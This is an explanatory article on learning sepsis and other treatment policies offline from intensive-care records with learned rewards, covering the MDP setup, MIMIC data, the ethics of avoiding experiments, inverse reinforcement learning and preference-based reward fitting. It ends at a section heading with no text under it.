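# Optimising treatment policies offline against a learned reward, without experiments on patients

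## Treatment as a sequence of decisions learned from records

Offline optimisation of treatment policies uses machine learning to look for better treatment rules in the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. The computer compares policies by a reward, a function that gives a number to each combination of state and treatment, and keeps the policy with the highest total reward. In much of the older work, researchers wrote the reward by hand. More recently, they have begun to fit it to recorded outcomes, clinical notes or clinicians' judgements, and a reward obtained this way is called a learned reward. During the learning, no patient receives a treatment that the computer chose, which is the method's main attraction for medicine.

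The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences may appear much later. Its medical uses range from ventilator settings to insulin doses, but Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that sepsis has become the field's recurring test case because its treatment is sequential, the stakes are high and large collections of records exist.

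### The running example

Sepsis is an infection accompanied by life-threatening organ failure. As part of treatment, doctors try to keep blood flowing to the organs, mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about how much of each to give and when. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs days later, so a dose that improves blood pressure at first may still be too large.

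To turn this into a decision problem, researchers usually divide the 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, from 24 hours before to 48 hours after, into 18 four-hour steps. At each step the policy picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four are the quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. The policy does not control antibiotics or anything else that happens to the patient. With 25 choices at each of 18 steps, even this reduced problem allows about 10²⁵ different courses of treatment, while a big study has only tens of thousands of patients.

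### States, actions and value

The formal framework is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions, and the example of the sepsis patient can illustrate them.

The state $s_t$ describes the patient at step $t$, often with 40 to 50 numbers such as blood pressure, heart rate, lactate, creatinine, urine output and age. The action $a_t$ is the pair of doses for the next four hours. The transition $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that a patient in state $s_t$ who gets action $a_t$ will be in state $s_{t+1}$ four hours later. Nobody can write this function down for a human body, and the records supply only samples from it. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number assigned to step $t$.

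A trajectory is one patient's recorded sequence of states and treatments. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state (a policy that always picks the same action in a given state is a special case), and the value of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

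Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $p_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories that would arise if the policy $\pi$ made the decisions, $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The optimiser searches for the $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi)$. Many algorithms do this using $Q^\pi(s, a)$, the expected return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ now and following $\pi$ from then on.

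*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough calculation of such a value. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. In the paper's sepsis data, 21% of patients died and the average trajectory had 13 steps. With $\gamma$ set to 0.95, the value of the doctors' decisions is about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. A policy under which nobody died would score about 51 over the same number of steps. As a side effect, discounting makes the score depend on when a patient dies or leaves. A death after three steps subtracts 86 points and a death after 18 steps only 40, while a survivor who leaves early scores more than one who leaves late. Some of this may match what doctors and patients want, but all of it is part of what the optimiser maximises.

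The behaviour policy is the way doctors chose treatments in the records. Nobody wrote it down as a rule, and it mixes the habits of many clinicians, so researchers have to estimate it from how often each action follows each state in the data. It matters because the records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors chose.

The framework also makes the strong assumption that the state holds everything about the patient's past that is relevant to what happens next. A few dozen numbers every four hours leave out much of a hospital stay, and the learned policy can depend on how the stay is summarised. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and learned a sepsis policy from it. They then repeated this four times with the same data and algorithms, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose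 the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. The clustering was deliberately crude, but they remark that one might innocently make this kind of simplification.

### From hospital records to trajectories

The data come from intensive care, where staff and machines record a patient's condition more often and in more detail than anywhere else in a hospital. A few hospitals have shared such records with researchers after removing identifying details. Much of the sepsis work uses versions of one database, MIMIC, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. It includes each patient's infusions, fluid output, vital signs, laboratory results, prescriptions and billing codes, with dates of death up to one year after the last discharge.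 To protect privacy, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random offset, which keeps the intervals between events intact. They did not clean the data, so implausible values may remain.

A companion collection of free text includes 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to Brown University's guide to the data. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a hospital stay to describe what happened during it, and they are one of the main raw materials for learned rewards. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) compares other databases, which have different strengths. The American eICU database covers 208 hospitals and 200,859 stays. HiRID, from Bern in Switzerland, has only about 34,000 admissions but a data entry every two minutes.

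None of these databases contains trajectories, so researchers have to build them. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They selected stays in MIMIC-IV that met the consensus definition of sepsis, had a discharge summary and lasted between 12 hours and 21 days. That gave 30,594 stays, of which 25,370 had usable data. They clipped impossible values and converted doses of other vasopressors to equivalent doses of norepinephrine. They filled in missing measurements with the most recent value and added the time since it was taken as a variable. Finally, they summarised the data in four-hour intervals, which produced a table of at most 18 rows for each patient, with a state and an action in each row.

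Each of these steps involves a choice. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) also covers sepsis in MIMIC-IV and uses the same 25 actions, but it has one-hour steps and stricter exclusions, and its final cohort is 7,501 patients.

The choice of interval can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at ten past nine and a doctor raises the insulin ten minutes later. If both events fall into one four-hour row, the usual alignment pairs the insulin with the sugar level of the *previous* row, and the high reading then looks like a result of the insulin. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found this reversal in over 70% of paired readings and adjustments for insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. Of the 50 medical studies they reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into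 regular intervals.

### Learning without trying anything out

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing what follows and adjusting its policy. If it overrates an action, it will sooner or later take that action, observe the bad result and correct itself. With patients, this would mean giving doses to find out whether they are harmful.

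In offline reinforcement learning, the program does not try out treatments during training. It learns from a fixed set of records that the behaviour policy produced, and the learned policy is, as Levine and colleagues put it, "only deployed after being fully trained". If the program overestimates the benefit of a dose that doctors hardly ever gave, it cannot correct the error by trying the dose, and nothing in the records will reveal it.

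The best-known early system of this kind is the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the value of its treatment choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices. The system learned from some 17,000 intensive-care cases and then recommended treatments for 79,000 others, on average with less fluid and more vasopressor than the patients had received, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*. No patient was treated on its advice. A reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

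### Why researchers want to learn the reward

The AI Clinician used a hand-written reward that gave credit for each patient who lived and a penalty for each who died. The usual figures are +100 and −100. Such a reward is simple, and survival is hard to object to as a goal, but it gives the optimiser little information.

Deaths are fairly rare. In one set of 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, which *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses, 1,881 died within 48 hours of the last observation, so fewer than one trajectory in ten carries the penalty. The reward also comes only at the end, after up to 18 decisions, and does not show which of them helped and which did harm. It leaves out most of what distinguishes one patient's illness from another's. Tan and colleagues point out that one survivor may recover fully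 while another leaves with lasting organ damage. Apart from the discount, both earn the same 100 points.

Researchers have tried to address the delay before the outcome is known by designing small rewards for improvements in the patient's measurements at every step. A common reward combines the SOFA score, which summarises how far the organs have failed, with blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. This solves the problem only if better measurements now mean better health later. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatment aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation ultimately worsened survival, and they defend survival at 90 days as the outcome that matters to patients.

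Even then, one has to decide when to count deaths. Xu and colleagues' baseline reward counts deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argue that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. This is a fair point about what the program can control, but it means that a patient who dies within a week of discharge counts as a success. Johnson and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in an earlier release of MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of intensive-care stays ended with death in hospital and 38.6% were followed by death within a year. Counting deaths within a year instead of deaths in hospital would therefore turn about 27 in every 100 stays from successes into failures.

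A learned reward is meant to give a fuller and earlier signal without writing all of this out as a formula. For example, Tan and colleagues had a language model grade discharge summaries from 1 to 5, then fitted a reward to the grades so that better-graded trajectories would have higher returns. The fitted function gives a number for every four-hour step and can distinguish a good recovery from a poor one. But it is a proxy for patient benefit, such as survival and recovery, fitted in the hope that it rises and falls with that benefit. Fitting also does not settle whose idea of a good outcome the function expresses. Zhao observes that learning a reward from preferences or language may make it easier to specify, but does not remove the value judgement.

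### The steps from records to patients

A complete project has six stages. Researchers first turn the records into trajectories, as described above. They then fit the learned reward from outcomes, notes or judgements and use it to score each step. Next, an optimiser searches for the policy with the highest expected return, usually with some restriction on treatments that rarely appear in the records. If a simulator (a computer model of how patients respond to treatment) exists, researchers can run the policy on virtual patients or train it there from the start. They then estimate the policy's value from the old records, which is difficult because other people's decisions produced those records. The last stage is a test on patients, which may start silently, with the system running in a hospital but its advice hidden from staff.

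Errors in the data or the reward carry through to the policy and its evaluation. A sepsis policy learned from badly aligned rows, or from a reward that omits kidney damage, can score very well in the optimiser, and an estimate based on the same rows and reward may well confirm that score. Zhao therefore treats a good score on historical data as an early result, not as evidence that care will improve. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, published between 2016 and 2026, 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation, two used a simulated environment, and three tested their policy prospectively on people.

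## The argument that staying offline protects patients

Researchers who learn treatment policies from old records usually give an ethical reason for doing so: online, the program's errors would happen to patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts medicine next to robots that cannot crash thousands of times and drones that cannot keep hitting obstacles: "A medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments." Written out in steps, the argument is:

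1. A program that learns online must try treatments whose effects it does not know.
2. Some of those treatments will harm the patients who receive them.
3. A program that learns offline tries no treatments on anyone.
4. Therefore offline learning keeps patients safe.

The strength of this argument varies between papers. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, write that exploring alternative treatments on patients is "strictly prohibited". Xu and colleagues also object to comparing candidate rewards by deploying them on patients, which they consider "ethically prohibitive", so they compare them on old records instead. Frost and colleagues leave room for trials, calling the risks of exploration "unjustifiable outside of a formal trial framework". Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*,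 say that offline methods avoid the ethical problems of real-time experiments, but add that privacy rules make the records harder to obtain and share.

The premises are mostly sound. A program that knew nothing about sepsis and had 25 combinations of doses to choose from would sooner or later give a lot of vasopressor to someone with normal blood pressure. But "offline" describes how the program learns, and the data may still come from an experiment. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call offline learning a "safer alternative to real-time exploration". Yet they collected their data by having 142 people make decisions about exercise prescriptions while a program picked the type of AI assistance at random. This was still exploration, though the risk was small.

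### Harm during learning and harm in use

A treatment policy can harm patients during learning, through the treatments the program tries, or later, when doctors or machines act on its recommendations. Offline learning prevents only the first kind of harm, since the policy is still untested on patients when it starts to influence their treatment. It may make the second kind worse, because an online learner can correct itself if it overestimates a dose's benefit, while a fixed policy keeps recommending that dose to every patient in the same state until somebody notices.

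*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline learning as suited to healthcare because experimenting on patients is risky, but also as prone to overconfidence about situations that the records rarely contain, which "could endanger patients". For example, a program might recommend very high airway pressures because, in a narrow and biased set of records, patients who received them were more often alive after 90 days. Such pressures can injure the lungs and leave survivors with lasting damage.

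To get from "no patient was harmed during learning" to "the policy is safe to use", the argument needs three more premises:

5. The learned reward tracks patient benefit, so that a policy which raises the reward also helps patients.
6. The records cover the treatments that the policy recommends, in the states where it recommends them.
7. Researchers can estimate the policy's value before use, well enough to recognise a bad policy.

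All three can be false even though the program never experimented on patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that a reward based only on blood pressure may lead to harmful doses of vasopressor. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are reliable only within the range of situations and treatments that the behaviour policy produced. A policy can improve on doctors only by departing from what they do, but the further it departs, the less relevant data there is and the harder its value is to estimate. For one sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues had records of 3,855 patients, but their estimate of its value was only as precise as one from a few dozen patients. They conclude that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice.

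The mathematics of the method shows the same dependence. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that learns how patients respond from old records and learns the reward from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. They prove a limit on how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$. Without constants and logarithmic factors, it has the form

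$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{H R_{\max}\, C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

Here $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions, $N_p$ the number of comparisons, $H$ the length of a trajectory and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return. $C_T$ and $C_R$ measure how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do. Quadrupling the number of recorded transitions halves the first term but doesn't reduce the second, which comes from errors in the learned reward. If doctors rarely gave the treatments that the best policy would give, $C_T$ can become so large that the limit is useless. The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the functions the program can fit, so it assumes part of premise 5.

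Many offline algorithms try to deal with poor coverage through pessimism, lowering a treatment's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate. This makes reckless recommendations less likely. But Zhao points out that pessimism cannot correct an estimate that is wrong because the records omit why doctors chose a treatment, and that it does not guarantee clinical safety.

Even if all three premises hold, they protect patients only on average. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* counts a treatment as harmful to anyone who does worse with it than without it, and notes that methods which maximise only the expected reward often overlook this harm. Suppose a drug saves ten out of every 100 patients and kills four who would otherwise have lived. Survival rises by six percentage points, so a policy that maximises survival gives everyone the drug. Another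 drug that saves six and kills nobody would raise survival by the same amount. The survival rates alone cannot distinguish the two drugs, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

### The missing feedback

Staying offline also has a drawback, because the program gets no data on what happens when someone follows its policy. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters by training pairs of programs with the same design on Atari video games. In each pair, an active program chose the moves, and a passive program learned from the same data in the same order. The active programs learned to play, but the passive ones generally failed. On average over 57 games, the two programs rated different moves best in more than 75% of situations. In about 12 of the games, the passive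 program greatly overestimated the value of some moves, and the error grew as training went on.

The researchers then tried a case that should have been easier. They copied a trained program, let the original keep playing without further learning, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started with the original's skill and quickly lost it in all but the easiest games. Passive programs did relatively better when the active program made more random moves, because the data then included more examples of inferior choices. This is a bad sign for medicine, because doctors avoid doses they believe are dangerous, so hospital records contain few examples of what those doses do.

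The experiment is a limited guide to medicine because it used games and a standard algorithm without the pessimism that many offline methods now add. Interaction also doesn't always correct errors. *DisCor* (2020) describes programs whose value estimates improved at first but then stalled far from the true values, even when the programs learned from their own current behaviour.

A bad reward is harder to detect than a bad prediction. If an online learner predicts 80 points and gets 20, it can correct its prediction. But if the points do not reflect the patient's health, the learner cannot detect the error, and somebody has to notice that patients are getting worse while the score goes up. Offline, nobody can notice this, because no patient has followed the policy. Xu and colleagues list the inability to verify rewards among the main problems of the field. As a partial substitute, they check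 whether trajectories with a high total reward belonged to patients who survived and whose organ function stayed close to its starting level. This tests the reward on treatments that doctors chose, but a policy that maximises the reward may choose quite different ones.

Frost and colleagues used a simulator to supply the missing feedback. They trained insulin policies offline on data from 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, then tested them on those patients. Policies trained on data in which each row covered four hours did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. The usual estimates of their returns, calculated from resampled data, were 1.5 to 3 times better than the returns they achieved. With real patients and no trial, the researchers would have had only these estimates to judge the policies by.

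### Rejecting bad policies before use

The best defence of offline work is that it can eliminate many bad policies before they reach anyone. Zhao argues that studies of old records can rule out policies with little support in the data and compare ways of setting up the problem, without exposing patients or staff. Buçinca and colleagues add that people can inspect a finished policy before they use it. If a sepsis policy gives vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, a doctor can spot this in a table of its recommendations and reject the policy. An online learner's policy is harder to inspect because it keeps changing while the learner treats patients.

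Rejecting a policy also takes less evidence than approving one. Researchers need all three of the extra premises to approve a policy, but they may be able to reject it just by seeing that doctors almost never gave the doses it recommends, because then nobody knows whether it is safe. Simulators can help with this screening too, although *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a simulator learned from data can amplify bias if it is wrong.

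### Usual care and equipoise

The best objection to this argument is that it compares experiments with usual care as if usual care did no harm. Gottesman and colleagues note that doctors differ widely in how they manage sepsis and that the right treatment targets are still unsettled. A patient's dose already depends partly on which doctor is on duty. This variation exposes patients to treatments that may be inferior, and because doctors do not assign doses at random, they learn little from it about which treatments are better.

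London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, traces medicine's long-standing rules for experimenting under such conditions to equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Charles Fried argued that an investigator with this uncertainty does not knowingly disadvantage patients by assigning their treatments at random. Benjamin Freedman found this too strict, since the first few results would sway the investigator and end the trial long before it could change medical practice. He argued that random assignment is also acceptable when expert clinicians honestly disagree, a condition he called clinical equipoise.

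London's example is high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for end-stage breast cancer. Many doctors were convinced that it was better than standard chemotherapy, while others thought it more likely to do harm. Fried's rule would have forbidden a trial if no individual doctor was uncertain, but Freedman's would have allowed one, which could have settled the dispute.

Clinical equipoise also sets a limit, which London calls "no impermissible gambles". If it would be wrong to give a patient a treatment when a better one is available, it is also wrong to include that treatment in a lottery, however small its chance. This rules out a program that picks at random among all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, but not a trial that compares less fluid with more in patients for whom experts disagree. The first two premises of the safety argument are therefore a good objection to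 unrestricted exploration but a weak one to controlled trials.

Old records are also most informative about treatments that many competent doctors already give to patients in a particular state, and these are often treatments that such a trial could acceptably test. The records usually contain little evidence about treatments that would be wrong to test. The two sets match only roughly, because some recorded doses were mistakes and others reflect unrecorded differences between patients.

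Some trials come close to online learning. In response-adaptive randomisation, the results so far change new patients' odds of receiving each treatment. Critics object that this destroys equipoise, because shifted odds imply that one treatment is worse, yet some patients are still assigned to it. London replies that the odds need not represent one decision-maker's beliefs. He treats them as the shares of fully informed experts who would favour each treatment in an ideal health system, and argues that a patient may receive any treatment that such a group still recommends. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* likewise traces the objection to the assumption that the odds express one person's beliefs. Whether adapting the odds saves patients from inferior treatment in practice is a separate question. London reports an apparent consensus that adaptive randomisation is less efficient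 than equal odds with only two treatments, but it seems to do well in some trials with more treatments and quick results.

### Micro-randomised trials

Researchers can experiment much more freely when a single decision can do little harm. In a micro-randomised trial, each participant is repeatedly randomised, often several times a day, to receive a small intervention or not. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that the probabilities are usually fixed and the outcome is a short-term response, so researchers can estimate how the effect varies with time and circumstances.

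In the ADAPT trial, described in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), patients in cardiac rehabilitation wear an activity tracker for about three months. Twice a day, an app has a 50% chance of sending them a suggestion to be active, which gives about 180 randomised decisions per person. Because the decisions are random, sicker patients do not systematically get more suggestions, as they might if doctors chose. The researchers use the data to build a simulator and to give the learning program in their next trial a better starting point. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a similar but more general cycle, with online learning during each deployment and offline analysis between deployments. They note that exploration still has limits, since people who find the messages a burden may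 delete the app.

In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) tested a program that learned online which messages to send people. With approval from an ethics board and the participants' consent, they randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to receive no extra messages, random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule, or messages chosen by the learning program. Participants could turn the notifications off. In the first month, the learning program's group increased their daily steps by 218 more than the group with random messages. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance for the main analysis, the difference fell to 147 steps and was no longer statistically significant.

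Sepsis doctors cannot experiment with vasopressors in this way. Zhao argues that caution should depend on whether an action can be reversed, so a low-stakes message can support careful online learning, but a drug or device may need prior evidence and close oversight. For sepsis, the realistic alternative to staying offline is a controlled trial of a few treatments that experts already defend, and offline work can help choose them.

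## Learning the reward from outcomes, clinical notes and clinicians' judgements

To learn a reward, a program needs some evidence of what good treatment is. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this evidence from the treatments that clinicians chose. Preference learning takes it from judgements about which of two trajectories went better, and those judgements can come from clinicians, recorded outcomes or clinical notes. (Some researchers instead have a language model write the reward as program code.)

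### Inferring goals from clinicians' choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded treatments and looks for a reward that would make them near-optimal. It assumes that clinicians have a consistent goal and usually choose treatments that serve it. One common way to write this down is

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

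Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the expected return, under a candidate reward $r$, of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably clinicians pick the best treatment. At $\alpha = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they choose the best treatment more often. The program starts with a candidate reward, computes $Q^*_r$ and the probability of the recorded treatments, then adjusts the reward to increase that probability. The output is a reward function and the policy that is optimal for it.

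Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used this formula to study how doctors take patients off a ventilator. Waiting too long risks complications, but acting too early may mean the breathing tube has to go back in. The researchers wrote a reward with seven terms, such as credit for stable vital signs and a penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator. Only the weights were learned, from 566 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. The researchers used another 141 admissions for testing.

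The program gave a weight of 0.26 to keeping vital signs in the normal range, 0.28 to time spent on the ventilator and only 0.02 to a return to the ventilator, compared with 0.14 each if the weights had been equal. The paper concludes that doctors give priority to the first two. Yet the policy based on these weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' decisions in the test data, and a policy based on equal weights matched 53.5%. Policies based on three sets of random weights matched only 14% to 24%, so the records rule out some goals but hardly favour the learned weights over equal ones. The direction of the ventilator term is also unclear, because the paper describes it as a cost but its published formula adds it to the reward.

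A reward with fixed terms can only reflect goals that the researchers thought of. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez learned a more flexible reward from records of how clinicians treated low blood pressure in 16,502 intensive-care patients, with five levels each of fluid and vasopressor. A neural network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish the clinicians' treatments and their results from those produced by the program's own policy. Treatments and results that looked more like the clinicians' received a higher reward, the policy adapted to the new reward, and the cycle repeated. Because the researchers could not test the policy on patients, they simulated its results by looking up similar patients who had received the same treatment.

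To make the reward readable, they divided blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate into low, medium and high ranges, and learned one reward value for each of the 243 combinations. An intensive-care doctor who inspected the result agreed with the highest and lowest rewards, which favoured good blood pressure and urine output. Some of the middle ones seemed wrong to him, such as those that put creatinine ahead of blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors do little to change creatinine. The order of these middle rewards also varied between training runs.

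The policy for this reward matched the clinicians' choices 64% of the time, compared with 74% for a program that imitated them, and it did worst at high doses. The readable reward also has no term for the dose. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out that doctors try to keep vasopressor doses low, but their reward can reflect this aim only through the drug's effects on the five measurements.

The third example concerns heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors adjust its dose using aPTT, a blood test that measures how long blood takes to clot. Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, fitted a neural network reward to data from 1,911 MIMIC-III patients. Training raised the reward along the clinicians' trajectories and lowered it along trajectories that the current policy generated in a learned model of how patients respond. As a check, they also scored the policy with a handwritten reward, which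 is close to 1 when the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. The policy's scores under both rewards rose during training.

Lim and Lee report that treatment succeeded in about 60% of episodes under the OMG-RL policy, more often than under the clinicians. But the clinicians' figure comes from real patients and the policy's from the learned model, so the difference may be due to the model rather than better treatment. An estimate from the real records showed little difference between OMG-RL and two policies trained on the handwritten reward. The OMG-RL policy also chose extreme doses more readily than clinicians did, which is odd because its reward was meant to capture their intentions. This may be because the state leaves out the aPTT, which doctors use to adjust heparin, so neither the reward nor the policy can take it into account.

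### Why good imitation does not reveal the goal

All three projects assume that clinicians act near-optimally. Xu, Kamra and Liu object in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that nothing guarantees this. The many clinicians whose decisions were recorded may also have had different goals. If doctors routinely give too much fluid, the method will infer that they value fluid or one of its effects, and the policy will repeat the mistake.

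Even a reward that fitted the clinicians' choices perfectly would have limited use, because it would make those choices exactly optimal and no policy could score higher. A policy can improve on clinicians only where they pursued their own goals inconsistently.

Even unlimited data often leaves many rewards possible, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. But their measure of error excludes differences that leave behaviour unchanged. Demonstrations also cannot determine the reward for combinations of state and treatment that the expert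 never produces. In medicine, these include many treatments that a new policy might recommend but doctors would not.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Preference learning does not assume that clinicians chose well. Its input is a set of pairs of trajectories with a judgement about which is better, and a badly treated patient is as useful for this as a well-treated one. The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present as a widely used model for training language models on human judgements. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under the reward being fitted, the probability that a judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

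$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

Suppose the returns are 2.0 and 1.0. Then $e^{2}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1}$ about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The program starts with an arbitrary reward function, calculates this probability for every pair, and adjusts the function to make the actual judgements more probable. For each pair it tries to reduce the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the judge's actual judgement. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the first trajectory and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second, so a wrong prediction leads to a larger correction. The resulting function gives a reward for every step, although nobody judged the steps individually.

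Xu, Kamra and Liu tried this on simulated patients. They had two programs treat the same virtual patient and judged which trajectory was better by a goal fixed in advance. In a cancer simulation with survival as the only goal, 31.5% of patients survived under a policy trained on the learned reward, compared with 27.0% for a handwritten reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 29.0% for a more elaborate handwritten reward. When the researchers made a small tumour and low toxicity separate goals, the policy trained on the learned reward still improved one but worsened the other.

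In the simulation, both programs treated the same patient from the same starting point, so any difference between the trajectories came from treatment or chance. Hospital records contain only one trajectory per patient, so a comparison has to pair different people. One of them may do better because they were less ill, and the fitted reward then has to account for differences between patients as well as between treatments.

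Clinicians' time is also limited. Some methods save it by asking only about the most informative pairs, and others take the judgements from text that clinicians have already written.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 12 and 11 give the same preference probability, 0.73, as returns of 2 and 1, so a constant added to every trajectory's return cannot be estimated from comparisons. The constant does not affect the ranking of policies, because it raises every policy's value equally.

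Adding a constant to the reward at every *step* leaves decisions unchanged only if treatment cannot affect the number of steps. One sepsis patient's trajectory may have three steps and another's 18, and an extra point per step would favour the longer one. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez mention adding 1 to every reward as a change that would alter no decision, which is true only under this condition.

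Comparisons also do not determine how the total reward is spread over time. Suppose a patient goes into shock in the first step, recovers in the second and leaves intensive care in the third. Rewards of 0, 0 and 2 credit the discharge, while rewards of 0, 2 and 0 credit the recovery from shock, but both give a return of 2. If the program moves the credit in the same way for all patients, comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish the two versions.

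The general form of this change is potential shaping:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is any function of the patient's state that is zero at the end of the trajectory. The amount $\Phi$ adds at one step is subtracted at the next, so over a whole trajectory all its terms cancel except the one for the first state. In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, $\Phi$ is 2 for a patient who has recovered from shock and 0 otherwise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping combined with a change of scale corresponds exactly to multiplying every return by a positive number and adding a constant.

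Skalse and colleagues note that potential shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so it would not affect an ideal optimiser. But it does make the reward harder for people to interpret. A low reward for one four-hour step does not reliably show that the dose in that step was a poor choice, because an equally good fit might assign the low reward to another step.

The scale of the reward depends on how consistent the judges are. If they prefer one trajectory to another 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1. If they prefer it 88% of the time, the returns differ by 2. When the judgements are derived from grades, the trajectory with the higher grade is always preferred. The program can then often keep improving the fit by making all the rewards larger, so researchers have to limit their size separately.

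### Grading discharge summaries

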